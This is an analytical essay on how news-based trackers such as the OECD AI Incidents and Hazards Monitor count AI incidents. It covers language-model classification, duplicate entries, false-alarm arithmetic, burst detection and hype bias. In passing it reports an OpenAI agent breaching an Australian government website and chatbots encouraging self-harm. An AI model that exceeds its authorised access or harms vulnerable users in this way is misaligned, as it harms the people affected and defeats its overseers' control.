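*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process the OECD has used since November 2024. The news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and tags each event with concepts. The monitor takes only events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". About 1,000 events a day pass this filter. The filter could exclude a story about "an algorithm" that wrongly cut people's benefits if Event Registry attached no AI tag, and no later step would restore the story.

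The OECD has published conflicting figures for how much news it scans. An older OECD note describes the 150,000 daily articles as English, but the post introducing the monitor gives 150,000 as the number of sources, with over a million stories a day. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of the world's news the monitor covers.

Language models then sort the 1,000 events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated, and a larger one, GPT-4o, reclassifies the rest. Running the smaller, cheaper model first saves money. At this stage, both models read Event Registry's summary of each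 event, not the articles.

Next, the models classify each article from its own text, and each article's label counts as one vote. If the summary suggested an incident but two of the event's three articles describe a hazard, the label changes to hazard. If no article describes either, the event is dropped. This is a sensible check on a bad summary, but it counts ten reprints of one agency story as ten votes.

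It is unclear from the methodology page whether an event is kept when only one of its ten articles qualifies. If one is enough, the amount of coverage again affects the count. Suppose each irrelevant article has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly labeled relevant. An irrelevant event with one article then has a 2 percent chance of being kept, while one with ten articles has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. Errors on articles about the same event tend to coincide, so the real difference would be smaller.

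Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary for each remaining event and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country. It writes the entry when the event enters the monitor, so a correction published a week later doesn't change it. The results can be inconsistent. On the OECD page, the summary of an entry dated November 9, 2026, says that AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad caused "significant financial fraud", but the explanation of the entry's label says that no harm has occurred and calls the event a hazard.

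To group similar events, the program finds the ten existing summaries whose embeddings are closest to the new summary's, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the program adds a new entry to the monitor. The two Bitcoin entries show that this check can fail even for events on the same day.

The program runs daily and handles events from one to four days old, so an event usually takes at least a day to appear. It keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that the program is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, think this has a real effect on the count, because articles about an incident often appear months or years afterwards. A lawsuit, a settlement and a new law might each bring an accident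 back into the news and produce another entry.

One entry on the OECD page illustrates the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. On November 10 the monitor listed an incident titled "Australia Establishes AI Regulator After OpenAI Agent Breaches Government Website". The new event was the creation of the regulator, but the program labelled the entry an incident because of the breach. If the monitor had also recorded the breach when it first became public, it has now counted the breach twice, and a chart by date would show the June breach as a November incident.

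### Changes that the methodology page leaves out

The OECD's methodology page had the same text in December 2026 as in September 2025, but the monitor has changed. Its explanations now refer to two labels that the page doesn't list: "Complementary Information", for updates and responses to earlier events, and "Beneficial Use".

"Beneficial Use" probably addresses an error in earlier entries, which listed helpful systems as hazards. In late June 2026, the OECD page listed an AI system as a hazard even though it helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot people who may be drowning. The generated explanation was that its use "could plausibly lead to preventing harm". A forest-fire prevention app by Mexican students and a disaster-mapping project in a South Korean city were listed as hazards for the same reason. The explanations from those days mention "Complementary Information", but "Beneficial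 Use" seems to have been added between then and November.

Adding the label was a good decision, but it means counts from June and November follow different rules. The OECD may also have replaced the language models, since GPT-4o was already old by 2026. Without a dated record of such changes, a researcher can't separate their effect from a change in the news.

The page also gives two different figures for the monitor's output. In one passage, analysing 1,000 events a day results in around 10 incidents or hazards, while in another the monitor detects 30 a day on average. The page doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure may be from before the program groups similar events and the lower one from afterwards, or one of them may be out of date.

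The totals on the public page help to choose between these explanations. The total was about 16,133 when the latest entry was from June 29, 2026, then 18,935 on November 10 and 19,660 on December 5. That is about 21 new entries a day over the first 134 days and 29 a day over the next 25. These totals count entries after grouping, so grouping can't explain the lower figure of 10, at least for 2026. That figure is probably out of date, or it counts something that the page doesn't define. The daily rates are approximate because the OECD has been reclassifying older events and some of the additions may date from earlier years.

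The increase from 21 to 29 a day doesn't necessarily mean AI was causing more harm, because one development can lead to several entries. At least four entries dated December 4 and 5 followed from US warnings that AI could break widely used encryption: the two Bitcoin entries, a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and a decision by Google and Mozilla to phase out an encryption standard. Even without the Bitcoin duplicate, the warnings account for three hazards.

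### Comparing the OECD monitor with other databases

Unlike the OECD monitor, which relies on language models, the AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit articles and on editors to decide whether each article describes a new incident or one already in the database. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents.

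Part of the gap comes from definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's hazards also include possible future harms. Leaving out the hazards reduces the ratio to about six to one. Some of the rest must come from the OECD monitor's much wider news coverage. Of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received, 123 named people had sent in 4,932, mostly after coming across an article in their own reading. Incidents that these people never read about are likely to be missing from the database.

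Errors in the OECD monitor also widen the gap. Besides splitting events, it includes what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern of harm rather than a single case. On December 4, for example, it listed AI-enabled fraud across Brazil as one incident. It also lists warnings, and five of its eight entries dated December 5 were hazards. Two of those were statements about the future, one by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and one by an investor in Anthropic.

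Composite entries remain a problem even in databases edited by people. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The number of conversations therefore grew at least five-thousandfold, while the number of entries grew sixfold. Most of the increase in conversations presumably comes from three composite entries, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

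Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That seems right for questions such as whether AI-enabled fraud affects at least hundreds of people. But their argument doesn't show that the growth rate is reliable, because duplicates may increase as the press pays more attention.

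Combining databases can make counts less reliable. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) studies 9,705 records: 7,027 from the OECD monitor, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 1,478 from AIAAIC, a manually compiled repository of incidents and controversies. The researchers didn't remove duplicates between the collections, so an incident that appears in all three can count three times. This may matter little for classifying how organisations respond to incidents, which is the study's purpose, but 9,705 isn't a count of distinct incidents. Some trackers also share the same records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares what each database counts, notes that the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new labels to records from the AI Incident Database. An increase in both is therefore only one piece of evidence.

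### Why rare events produce many false alarms

The OECD monitor's task is hard partly because real incidents are a small share of AI news. Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards, a base rate of 1 percent. A first model has 90 percent recall, so it finds 9 of the 10. It also wrongly accepts 2 percent of the 990 others, or about 20. The user gets about 29 items, of which 9 are real, and precision is only 31 percent. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

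precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

A second model now checks the 29 items. It keeps 95 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The results below are averages over many days.

| Stage | Real events | False items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10 | 990 | 1% | 100% |
| After the first model | 9 | 19.8 | 31% | 90% |
| After the second model | 8.55 | 1.98 | 81% | 86% |

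The second model greatly improves precision but slightly lowers recall. It can't raise recall because it never receives the events that the first model rejected. An operator would therefore want a lenient first model and a strict second one. At this scale, a person could also do the second check, since reading 29 summaries takes perhaps half an hour.

If 30 of the 1,000 events were real, the same two models would reach 58 percent precision after the first check and 93 percent after the second. But the OECD's two output figures, 10 and 30, are not base rates, because both are counts of what the monitor accepted, including its mistakes.

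False alarms can also make incidents appear to increase when they haven't. Suppose the number of AI events doubles to 2,000 a day because the press is writing more about AI, while the number of real incidents stays at 10. The first model alone would let through about 40 false items, and its daily total would rise from 29 to 49. With both models, the total would rise from 10.5 to 12.5. Showing incidents as a share of all AI events helps guard against this. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share stayed stable. According to the monitor's public page, the share has fallen. Either way, much of the growth in the count has come alongside growth in AI news.

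### Measured error rates

Published accuracy figures can mislead when real incidents make up a much larger share of the test set than of the news. The OECD reports 89 percent precision and 90 percent recall for the classifier it used before November 2024. Its test set had 245 real incidents and 94 other examples, so 72 percent of the examples were real incidents. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 other examples, or 29 percent. If it screened 1,000 articles a day and 1 percent described real incidents, the same error rates would have let through 9 real incidents and 287 false ones a day, for a precision of 3 percent.

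The real precision was probably much higher than that, because the testers deliberately chose negative examples that resembled incidents, and most AI news is easier to reject. But it could also have been far below 89 percent, and the test results aren't enough to tell. A separate model that sorted incidents into categories had only 57 percent precision on the type of harm. The methodology page gives no error rates for the language models that replaced these two.

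For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label passages about AI in the annual reports of British companies and checked 474 passages by hand. For mentions of AI adoption, risk and suppliers, the model's recall was between 91 and 97 percent and its precision between 57 and 82 percent. For harm that AI had already caused, a very rare category, the model labelled 40 passages and was wrong on all of them, because the sample contained no real cases.

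Across all 24,189 passages, the harm label appeared only nine times, and the researchers judged five correct. Nine is far fewer than 40 errors in 474 passages would suggest, so the model or its settings may have changed between the two runs. Company reports also differ from news, but the test still shows that a model can work reasonably well on common categories and be useless on a rare one, so someone should read every item in a category this small.

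### Why a second model may add less than expected

The calculation with two models assumed that the second would reject nine out of ten false items. That is reasonable only if the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o come from the same company, which probably trained them on similar data with similar methods. In the OECD's process, they also apply the same definitions to the same summary. If Event Registry's summary wrongly implies that someone was hurt, even a better model can't detect the error from that summary.

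If the second model kept half of the false items instead of a tenth, 9.9 false items would remain, and precision would be 46 percent instead of 81. Nobody outside the OECD can say which figure is closer to its monitor's actual precision, but the lifeguard, forest-fire and disaster-mapping entries suggest that some errors are systematic. The explanations for all three classed preventing harm as a kind of hazard, and a second model that applied the definition the same way would have approved them all.

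The OECD's article vote gives the models different text to read, so it helps with bad summaries but not with a misunderstood definition, which would affect every article equally. To address the second problem, an operator could use a model from another developer, rewrite the instructions for the second check, or limit that check to a narrower question, such as who suffered the harm.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models, including ones from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, separately classify 6,639 security flaws and other AI incidents. It treats agreement among all three as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. The study considers its measurements weaker for the 342 incidents drawn from news-style summaries, the only kind of text a news dashboard has, than for the 6,297 drawn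 from technical security records.

Language models can agree on a label and still be wrong. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), one researcher labelled 100 AI incidents without seeing the models' votes, to check whether the models could recognise cases of people relying too much on AI. The reported rates imply that the models unanimously marked 37 incidents and the researcher also marked 37, but only 26 were the same. If these rates are right, the models flagged 11 incidents wrongly and missed 11 others, even though the totals matched. The exact rates are uncertain because, according to the paper, half of the sample came from incidents that the models had unanimously marked, which would be 50 rather than 37.

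## Separating unusual activity from random variation

Even if a program grouped and labelled every article correctly, its counts would rise and fall from hour to hour without any change in AI development. A dashboard that reports surges therefore compares the current count with a baseline, an estimate of the normal level for that topic, and sends an alert when the difference passes a threshold meant to exclude ordinary variation.

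### Choosing the baseline

Many programs express the difference as a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the current count, μ is the average of past counts, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the average. An earlier version of World Monitor's guide rates a z-score of 1.5 as low severity, 2 as medium and 3 as high.

Whether a count looks unusual depends heavily on which past counts go into the average. GDELT Project's *GCP Timeseries API Explorations* describes a test in which a Google service compared one hour of news with the previous 72 hours. The service didn't flag the Super Bowl, because mentions had been climbing steadily for six days and the latest hour continued the climb. It did flag the television show "Dancing on Ice", which had received few mentions until noon that day. The same method could miss an AI model's launch if the press had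 spent the previous week reporting rumours of it.

News volume also follows the working week. Suppose a topic gets 30 articles on each weekday and 9 on each weekend day, an average of 24 a day. Every ordinary weekday is then 25 percent above average, while a Saturday with 18 articles, double the usual number, is below average. Separate baselines for each day of the week solve this but require a long history of data.

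World Monitor keeps a separate baseline for each combination of weekday and month, such as Thursdays in January, over a 90-day window. It reports an anomaly only after the baseline has ten readings. A month has at most five Thursdays, so one reading a day would never be enough. The program presumably takes several readings a day, in which case all ten could come from a single Thursday.

World Monitor's baselines cover types of activity, including news, by region, according to *GetTemporalBaseline*, its reference page for programmers. They can therefore show that a Thursday was unusually busy for news, but not that there were unusually many articles about Nvidia that day. For individual keywords, World Monitor compares the last two hours with the past seven days, a period that mixes weekdays, weekends and nights.

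A dashboard also needs to correct for the total volume of news, most simply by tracking each topic's share of all articles. A topic with 30 of 1,000 articles on Friday and 12 of 400 on Saturday has a steady share of 3 percent. Wikimedia's *WE5.5.3*, a project record from the organisation behind Wikipedia, describes a detector that similarly adjusts each page's traffic for the traffic of the whole site, which cancels the daily cycle. But shares can mislead when one story dominates the news. If another story adds 1,000 articles to Friday's total, the topic's share halves even though reporters wrote about it as much as before.

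### World Monitor's alert rules

World Monitor sends a "velocity spike" alert when mentions of a topic double and at least six sources an hour report it. The six-source minimum prevents an alert when a topic goes from one article to two. It also makes small AI stories hard to detect. The technology edition's AI category has only four feeds, so a story can't reach six sources unless feeds in other categories carry it too.

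World Monitor's "convergence" alert requires three types of source to report the same story within 30 minutes. The six possible types are news agencies, governments, defence and security specialists, major outlets, the financial press and the technology press. World Monitor counts a match as confirmation by several independent channels, although all three sources may be repeating one press release.

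Big running stories can also meet the convergence rule by chance. Suppose the program treats all coverage of US chip exports as one story, and each of the six types has a 25 percent chance of publishing something about it in any half-hour. If they publish independently, at least three will do so in 17 percent of half-hours, or about eight times a day.

World Monitor's "triangulation" rule requires a news agency, a government source and a defence or security specialist to report the same thing, which it calls the "gold standard" for confirming breaking news. Three such sources will rarely agree by chance, but the rule works better for news about wars than for news about AI models. Its examples of government sources are American bodies such as the White House and the Pentagon, and its specialists include Defense One and Bellingcat. A decision on chip exports could meet the rule, but the launch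 of Kimi K3.1 Pro almost certainly wouldn't, because American government bodies don't normally announce Chinese language models.

### How many alerts chance produces

The velocity rule is precise enough to estimate its false alarms. Suppose an average of three sources an hour report on a topic, and each report arrives independently of the others. The hourly count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k reports is

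P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the average, here 3. The probabilities of zero to five reports add up to 91.6 percent. In the remaining 8.4 percent of hours, six or more sources report on the topic by chance, which satisfies both parts of the rule. A dashboard following 100 such topics checks 2,400 topic-hours a day and would send about 200 false alarms.

Suppose five of the topics also have a real surge that day, each lasting an hour and tripling the average to nine sources. The rule would have an 88 percent chance of catching each surge, so it would find four or five of them among about 205 alerts. Its precision would be about 2 percent.

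This rule produces the most false alarms when topics average three sources an hour. If they averaged one, chance would produce between one and two false alarms a day across the 100 topics, because an alert would require six sources, six times the normal level. But the rule would then miss almost every real doubling. If they averaged ten, an alert would require 20 sources, and there would be about eight false alarms a day.

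The number of false alarms also depends on how the program applies the rule. World Monitor's documentation says it compares the news with the previous snapshot. If that snapshot covers the previous hour, an alert also requires that hour to have been fairly quiet, and the 200 false alarms fall to about 135. On the other hand, World Monitor checks news feeds every five minutes. If it applies the rule at each check, six reports between 9:20 and 10:20 can trigger an alert even if neither clock hour contains six.

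### Why clustered news is worse

The Poisson calculation assumes that reports arrive independently at a constant rate, but news arrives in clusters because reporters work similar hours and one article prompts others. Suppose a topic averages two sources an hour for 18 hours of the day and six an hour for the other six. The overall average is still three an hour, but six or more sources report in 15 percent of hours, so 100 topics produce about 360 alerts a day. The extra alerts reflect real bursts of writing, but these can occur without any new development in AI.

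Clustering also makes a higher threshold less effective. A threshold of ten sources would cut false alarms to between two and three a day if reports were independent, but about 50 a day would remain in the clustered example.

Real counts can vary much more than they would if events were independent and followed a Poisson distribution. In an example from World Monitor's documentation, 50 military flights, against an average of 15, are 3.3 standard deviations above normal, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation would be about 4, and 50 flights would be nine standard deviations above normal. A program that assumed a Poisson distribution would therefore greatly exaggerate how unusual the flights were.

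If the busy hours come at the same time each day, a separate baseline for each hour removes most of the false alerts they cause. It can't remove those caused by follow-up articles, because their timing depends on when the first article appeared.

### Kleinberg's burst detection

A fixed threshold treats each hour or day separately, so a long surge with one quiet day in the middle looks like two. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) proposed a method that analyzes the whole sequence of counts. In its simplest form, a topic is always in one of two states, normal or bursting, each with its own expected rate of documents. The program finds the sequence of states that best fits the counts, with a penalty for each burst it starts. It therefore ignores brief rises and doesn't end a burst because of one slow day.

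One version of the method uses the topic's share of all documents, so it corrects for total volume automatically. If r of a day's d articles are about the topic, treating the day as part of a burst improves the fit by

r ln(p₁/p₀) + (d − r) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the topic's overall share and p₁ is its expected share during a burst. A negative result means that the normal state fits better. In the standard setting, starting a burst costs ln n, where n is the number of days, and ending one costs nothing.

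Suppose a dashboard collects 1,000 AI articles a day for 30 days, and 2 percent of them mention a certain company. The operator sets the burst share in Kleinberg's method at 4 percent, and the penalty for starting a burst is ln 30, or 3.4. On three consecutive days the company appears in 38, 26 and 41 articles. Using the burst share for those days instead of the usual 2 percent changes the fit by +6.5, −2.1 and +8.6. The drop on the second day is smaller than the penalty for starting a new burst, so the method records one three-day burst. A fixed threshold of 30 articles would have recorded two bursts. It would also have flagged an isolated day with 33 articles. Kleinberg's method would not, because the fit improves by only 2.9, which is less than the penalty.

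The method is better suited to reviewing the past than to sending alerts. At the end of the second day, the program would have marked the burst as over, then reversed that result a day later. A change in vocabulary can also look like a change in subject. Kleinberg found bursts for "how" and "some" in the titles of computer science papers, which reflected fashions in wording. Builders can try the method with a free R package, documented by Binder in *kleinberg {bursts}*.

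Kleinberg also tested whether chance could explain the bursts in an archive of 34,344 of his own emails. He kept the arrival times but randomly reassigned the messages to them, which broke any link between words and dates. He then added up the weights of all the bursts, where a burst's weight is how much it improves the model's fit. The total was 369,980 for the real archive and averaged 25,141 across 100 shuffled versions. Dashboard operators could estimate false alarms the same way, without labelling any articles, by shuffling a month of stored articles, running the alert rule and counting the alerts. This would show how many alerts chance produces, but not how many come from follow-up coverage.

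### The cost of stricter rules and longer windows

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real surges. The table shows this for 100 topics that each average three sources an hour, assuming independent reports.

| Sources needed in an hour | False alarms a day | Chance of catching an hour when the average doubles | Chance when it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 201 | 55% | 88% |
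| 7 | 80 | 39% | 79% |
| 8 | 29 | 26% | 68% |
| 9 | 9 | 15% | 54% |
| 10 | 3 | 8% | 41% |

In the earlier example with five real surges a day, requiring ten sources would raise precision from 2 percent to about 44 percent, but the dashboard would miss three of the five.

Counting reports over a longer window makes better use of the same data, because random variation partly averages out. Suppose the program sends an alarm when it counts at least 15 reports in three hours, where nine are normal. It sends about 33 false alarms a day, close to the 29 it sends when the threshold is eight reports in one hour. If activity doubles for the whole three hours, the three-hour rule detects the surge 79 percent of the time. The one-hour rule, applied once in each of those hours, detects it at least once 59 percent of the time.

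The longer window is slower, however, and misses more short surges. If activity triples for a single hour, the three-hour count detects it 53 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the one-hour rule.

Meltwater, a media monitoring company, has used a much stricter rule for news. It compares one day with the past 14 and sends an alert only when the count is at least five standard deviations above average. For a topic that averages three independent reports an hour, an alert would require 115 reports in a day instead of the usual 72, a rise of 60 percent. The same standard applied to a single hour would require 12 reports, four times the usual number. Counting by day can therefore detect a smaller percentage rise with few false alarms, but the alert may come a day late. The two-week baseline also contains only two of each weekday, too few to correct reliably for weekly patterns.

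The best time window depends on how busy the topic is. In a project on incidents reported to city authorities, Microsoft (2019) used one-hour windows for large cities such as San Francisco and 24-hour windows for small ones. The best window also depends on what the user will do with the alert. According to Twitter, a marketing team can tolerate many false trends as long as it finds the real ones, while a company managing its supply chain may need fast, precise alerts. Someone following AI progress can usually wait a day, because the delay doesn't change a monthly count of model launches, but an engineer whose product depends on an AI provider needs to learn of an outage sooner.

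### What the confidence scores mean

World Monitor attaches a confidence score of between 60 and 95 percent to its signals. The scores measure the strength of the pattern, and World Monitor's documentation reports no test of them against outcomes, so readers cannot assume that about 80 of every 100 alerts marked 80 percent will be right. The scorecard in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) covers the site's separate forecasts, and its figures were withdrawn in October 2026 as a result of an audit.

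When a share price moves by at least 2 percent, the program searches the news for related terms to explain the move. It assigns 95 percent confidence to an exact match with the company's name and 60 percent to a match with a related company. These scores reflect how closely the article matches the company, not how likely the news is to have moved the price. For the chipmaker Broadcom, the search terms include "AI chips" and "nvidia". Some article mentions Nvidia on almost any day, so the program could label nearly every large move in Broadcom's shares as explained.

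World Monitor has tested at least one of its other threshold rules, which was meant to mark a story as "fading" when its importance score fell below half its peak. When World Monitor replayed the rule on 14,000 stored records, it fired 673 times. Of these, 670 were on stories in the two lowest severity levels, and none were on the 679 records in the two highest. This happened because the scoring formula gives severity a weight of 55 percent and recency only 10 percent. A serious story couldn't lose half its score unless its severity changed, while a minor one did so once its article was more than a day old. The rule measured the age of articles instead of a loss of interest, and World Monitor doesn't use it in its news feed.

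## Correcting for hype and checking a reported development

Many of a dashboard's false alarms are due to chance, and more data or a stricter threshold reduces them. Neither does much about hype bias, the systematic overstatement that occurs when promoted claims get more coverage than their substance warrants. Articles based on the same press release all err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the error the way it partly cancels random errors.

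### Why more sources don't remove hype

Suppose a new model scores 5 points higher than its predecessor on a fair set of tests, but the company publishes only the tests that flatter it, on which the gain averages 12 points. Reporters then pick different tests from the company's list, round the numbers or misread them. The gain given in article i is

xᵢ = g + b + eᵢ

where g is the true gain of 5 points, b is the shared bias of 7 points, and eᵢ is the article's own random error. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of n articles has a random error of about 4/√n. For one article that is 4 points, and for 100 articles it is 0.4.

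The average of 100 articles will therefore be very close to 12. A 95 percent interval calculated from the articles alone would be roughly 11.2 to 12.8, which excludes the true gain of 5. Adding more articles narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias they share. One outside tester with a random error of 4 points would usually come closer to the truth than the average of all 100 articles, because the tester doesn't share that bias.

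Hype distorts comparisons between launches because companies don't overstate every launch equally. They promote some products much harder than others, and a famous laboratory has a larger press office than an obscure one. A rising indicator may therefore partly reflect more promotion.

### Who supplies AI news

The size of the shared bias depends partly on how much AI news starts with the companies. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, published a study of eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics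 and six times as many as relied on government.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat counted people quoted in one American newspaper, while the earlier study counted articles in six British outlets, so the two figures don't show that the industry's share doubled after 2018.

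Journalists have good reason to quote a company, since its engineers usually know the product best, but doing so may make their articles more favourable. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) measured this in *Disappointment or hype?*, using 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Their coders recorded whether each article emphasised benefits or costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product it discussed, including university researchers who had helped to develop it.

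| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference is large, but citing developers may not fully explain it. A reporter covering a launch will naturally call the developer, while one covering a wrongful arrest may not need to. The favourable articles may also have been right. A dashboard could still use the table's three groups to correct for hype, with a classifier labelling each article by who it cites and each group plotted separately. If coverage of a product grows only among articles that cite nobody except its developer, promotion is a likely explanation.

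The choice of outlets also affects how positive the coverage looks. In the same sample, 58 percent of the Wall Street Journal's articles mostly emphasised benefits, compared with 29 percent of the Washington Post's. An operator who added several business feeds would probably see more positive AI coverage that same day.

The evidence for 2026 is mainly the judgement of journalists and researchers. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) reports on a March conference where Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center said that reporters often cover announcements without checking later whether the claims came true. Akshat Rathi of Bloomberg said that much AI coverage cites no experts at all, which he considered a red flag. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon described a tendency to accept developers'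 claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, blamed the speed of the news for the lack of follow-up.

A program can easily do some of this follow-up, because it can keep checking a story that is no longer news. When Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, a dashboard could have stored the promise and checked Hugging Face on that date. After a year or two of these checks, the operator would know how often each company keeps its promises, which is better evidence about the next promise than the number of articles repeating it.

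### Counting mentions doesn't measure hype

The *AI Hype Monitor*, a demonstration dashboard for the news-data service Bigdata.com, counts the companies, products and places that appear alongside AI terms in the past 48 hours of news, ranks them, and shows the percentage change in their mentions. It also uses an AI research agent to find topics whose discussion has grown quickly over the past 24 hours. None of the steps in its description compares a claim with evidence, so the page measures attention rather than hype. Measuring hype would also require an estimate of what a product can do, because hype is the gap between that and the attention the product gets.

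The number of times people mention an AI model online can be a poor measure of a development's importance. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted weekly mentions of five families of models in posts from AI-related and academic communities on the social network between January 2025 and August 2026. Mentions of Grok jumped when xAI released Grok 4 and again during a scandal over child sexual abuse material. A mention counter would show both as surges of interest in Grok. The release of Gemini 3, one of the leading models of late 2025, produced only a modest rise in mentions.

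Another approach is to look for exaggerated language. Hollanek's *AI Hype Monitor*, a brief for a Cambridge student project that happens to have the same name, proposes a tool to flag misleading metaphors and comparisons in AI news on social media. Such a tool could catch an article that describes a chatbot as a digital brain, but flagging exaggerated wording does not identify false claims. The tool might flag "the first model to score 100 percent" even if that were true, and it would miss a false training cost stated in plain language.

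Vicsek and colleagues found hype language in only a small number of articles, usually in one or two sentences linked to people from the industry. A program that gives each article a single label could easily miss those sentences, so it would do better to label each sentence and record who was speaking.

### DeepSeek and the month before the crash

Attention can also come well after the development itself. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a paper putting the training cost of its V3 model at less than $6 million, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. On the evening of January 27, Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost 17 percent that day,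 wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value.

By then, the cost figure had been public for about a month and R1 for a week. *DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025), a Fortune newsletter sent the morning after the fall, mentioned that the magazine had already written about the company the previous week. A dashboard that dated the development by the peak in coverage or the fall in share prices would have put it in late January, although DeepSeek had published its low training cost in December.

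Part of the delay may have been sensible. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that prices moved after the first figures on R1's use and the first outside analyses had circulated. Investors who waited for this information had better evidence than those who acted on the announcement.

DeepSeek's release also combined claims of very different quality. The company's published results put R1 level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and anyone with enough hardware could test that because DeepSeek had released the weights. Outsiders couldn't check the training cost this way. DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.576 million, compared with outside estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The V3 figure left out earlier research and trial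 runs, and Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's claims of efficiency. A dashboard therefore has to discount each claim separately, because a fixed percentage discount on everything from DeepSeek would have understated the model's ability and might still have understated its cost.

Investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for AI chips, but Taboga reports that demand didn't decline over the following eighteen months, while use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply. On Bluesky, mentions of DeepSeek fell to a low, flat level after the launch and never came near their peak again. The two trends aren't strictly comparable, because the usage trend covers all Chinese and open-weight models and the mentions cover one company's name in selected communities. But someone who followed only the mentions might have concluded that Chinese models had been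 a fad.

Attention doesn't always lag by the same amount, so a dashboard can't correct for the delay by shifting all its dates equally. In a second Chinese example, markets reacted almost immediately when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, fell 1.5 percent around each release, but the equal falls don't show that the developments were equally large, because the losses were distributed differently. Nvidia lost 17 percent around the first release and 4.6 percent around the second, when the largest losses were at two other Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI (35.1 percent) and MiniMax (17.1 percent). Taboga interprets the second release as news about competition between model developers, because Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models and came with no claim of unusually cheap training.

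Even that interpretation is uncertain because the July period also included company earnings reports, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate their effects from those of the release. If a dashboard automatically attributed the day's market losses to the day's biggest AI story, the data couldn't show that the story caused them.

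### Coverage that understates progress

News can also make AI look weaker or slower than it is. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied came from the year before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. More of them described AI as falling short of earlier promises than used hype language, and over half mentioned limits to what it could do. The number of AI articles in the three newspapers had fallen since peaking in 2019, so a dashboard built on their coverage would have shown the field losing momentum shortly before one of its biggest surges.

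Some of the negative tone has little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, using 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, all published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models classified each article's tone. An estimated 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But the share was even higher, at 41 percent, for North American articles about other subjects.

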